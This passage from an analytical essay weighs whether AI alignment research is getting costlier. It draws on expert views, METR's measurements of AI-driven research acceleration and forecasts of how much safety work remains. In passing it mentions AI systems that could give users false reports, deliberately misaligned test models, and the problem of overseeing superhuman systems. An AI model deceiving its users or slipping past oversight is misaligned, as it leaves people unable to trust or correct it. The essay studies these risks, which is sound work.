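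Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they understand human values fairly well without anyone specifying them. Developers also release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, which lets them learn from their mistakes. Ten years ago, many researchers thought they would have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

Neither of these came from spending on safety research. Developers trained models on human text because it made them capable, and some alignment problems became easier as a result. The 2026 essay gives another example. Researchers once worried that an AI might develop concepts so alien that nobody could explain to it what a diamond was. A language model learns human concepts from the start, so the problem mostly disappeared. Dividing the fall in Dalrymple's estimate by the field's budget would therefore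 make safety research look far more productive than it was. The old problems could come back if developers switched to a different kind of AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, agrees that most current language models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that the hardest part is still to come. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect, he would put alignment at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's scale. He told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. His colleague Jan Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

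Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso largely agree about existing models but disagree about future ones. If Garriga-Alonso is right, future safety findings will resemble past ones, and developers can keep learning from failures. If Hubinger is right, costs could jump when people can no longer tell whether a model's work is good, and a smooth record until then would give little warning. Leike thinks developers can improve safeguards step by step alongside their models, but this works only while they can recognise a failure.

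The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the safety standards for nuclear reactors. To prove that improvement through testing alone, they would need millions of times as many trials.

### Choosing the easy problems

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the field's visible progress is misleading. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

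He describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to work out how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when a false report would fool its users. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small results and feels he is making progress. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see his results, but they can't easily see whether those results matter for human survival. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on what is easy, even if nobody intends it.

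Wentworth adds that people also avoid hard problems before any selection pressure acts. A researcher who sees no way to start on a hard problem turns to a simpler version that might be useful later. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because he thinks they can see how to approach the core problems. If he is right, the field is short of people with a particular kind of training, and adding ordinary graduates wouldn't much reduce the effort each hard finding takes.

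This would make the field's problems look like less work than they are. Suppose the field needs ten easy findings that take one person-year each and ten hard ones that take a hundred each. If researchers do the easy ones first, each of the first ten findings will take one person-year, and the eleventh will take a hundred. Rescher also expected researchers to make the easy discoveries first, but in his account they can tell that those are running out because each new discovery takes more effort. In Wentworth's account, they can keep finding new easy problems and never learn how much work the hard ones take.

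McAleese's list partly supports this. The active groups he categorises as agent foundations (the mathematics of what agents and goals are) or theoretical AI safety research have about 12 staff in total, or 2 per cent of the technical staff he lists. But he assigns each organisation to a single category, so this count leaves out theorists in larger organisations. For example, he puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability.

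A small share doesn't prove that priorities are bad either. Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and accepts that his selection model would work the same way if they were the right ones. Work on easy problems can also lead to work on harder ones. Hubinger, for example, values small, deliberately misaligned models because researchers can test their methods on them and try again.

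Wen and colleagues report that they have far more promising research directions than people. This is hard to reconcile with the field having run out of easy findings, although it fits Wentworth's view that there are many tractable but unimportant problems. They made this claim while presenting a system that automates research, which is more attractive if researchers are scarce.

### The pace of capability research

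Safety research can become more productive and still fall behind if AI capabilities improve faster. The best recent evidence on how fast capabilities are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to review internal data and interview about fifteen staff.

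METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

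Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public figures are therefore better evidence that there is an acceleration than of its exact size.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much extra research labour the doubling would take. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast. Finding better methods takes research labour as well as computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Because each improvement makes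 the next one harder to find, Cotra raises the current figure to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

If Cotra is right, capability research is speeding up even though each advance takes more work, because AI adds labour faster than the required work grows. Safety researchers can use the same AI systems, so they may get a similar boost on problems where progress can be clearly scored. METR's estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI speeds up research that only experts can judge.

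If each advance in capability requires the same number of new safety findings, safety research has to move twice as fast when capability does. With the amount of crowding economists assume for research in general, that takes about 2.5 times as many researchers, which the field would reach in roughly five years at its recent growth rate. If capability moves only 1.4 times as fast, which is the lower estimate, the field would have enough researchers in a little over two years. AI labour could close the gap much sooner, but only for the work it can do well.

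AI labour may help alignment research less than it helps capability research. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving but warn that it may improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers can get feedback more easily. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can reserve the longest experiments for the best ideas. They also suggest looking for quick tests that predict the results of slow experiments.

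Their warning is a forecast, and the gap could narrow if capability research faces the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers who want models to complete month-long projects will have to wait for the results of long projects too. But they can sell a model that usually succeeds, while a safety team may need to find a failure that occurs once in thousands of runs.

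### How far to trust the experts

Experts have recently done poorly at forecasting a much easier question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They were forecasting something measurable, less than a year ahead, in a field they followed closely, and estimates of how much alignment work remains have none of those advantages. The error isn't a reason to be more pessimistic about safety costs, since experts who underestimate how much AI helps with research could also underestimate how much it will help safety research.

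People's views on alignment also affect whether they stay in the field. Garriga-Alonso left when he decided that the problem was mostly solved. McAleese records that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the home of some of the most pessimistic researchers, ended its technical research in 2024, and lists it as an advocacy group from that year. A survey of working alignment researchers would miss both, and would tend to find people who think the problem is hard enough to need them but not hopeless. The 2026 essay raises the same concern about the curve for Anthropic's views on Olah's diagram, which peaks between steam engine and Apollo, because a company that emphasises safety attracts people who already think that way.

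Expert judgement is more useful where people with different outlooks agree. Hubinger and the more hopeful researchers all think current models are better aligned than they once feared, and Hubinger, Leike and Greenblatt all treat oversight of superhuman systems as the main unsolved problem. This agreement is a good reason to record the costs of oversight research separately, but it isn't evidence of how fast those costs will rise.

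Most of these experts were estimating how difficult alignment is overall, whether they gave an extinction risk or a position on Olah's scale. Their answers don't show whether research gets costlier as it progresses. Someone could think that alignment is nearly solved and that each remaining finding will cost ten times as much as the last. Greenblatt comes closest to addressing returns when he says that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and estimates that a serious international effort could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. But his estimate assumes political will, coordination between countries and far more spending on safety, which together could bring large gains even if each extra researcher added less than the one before.
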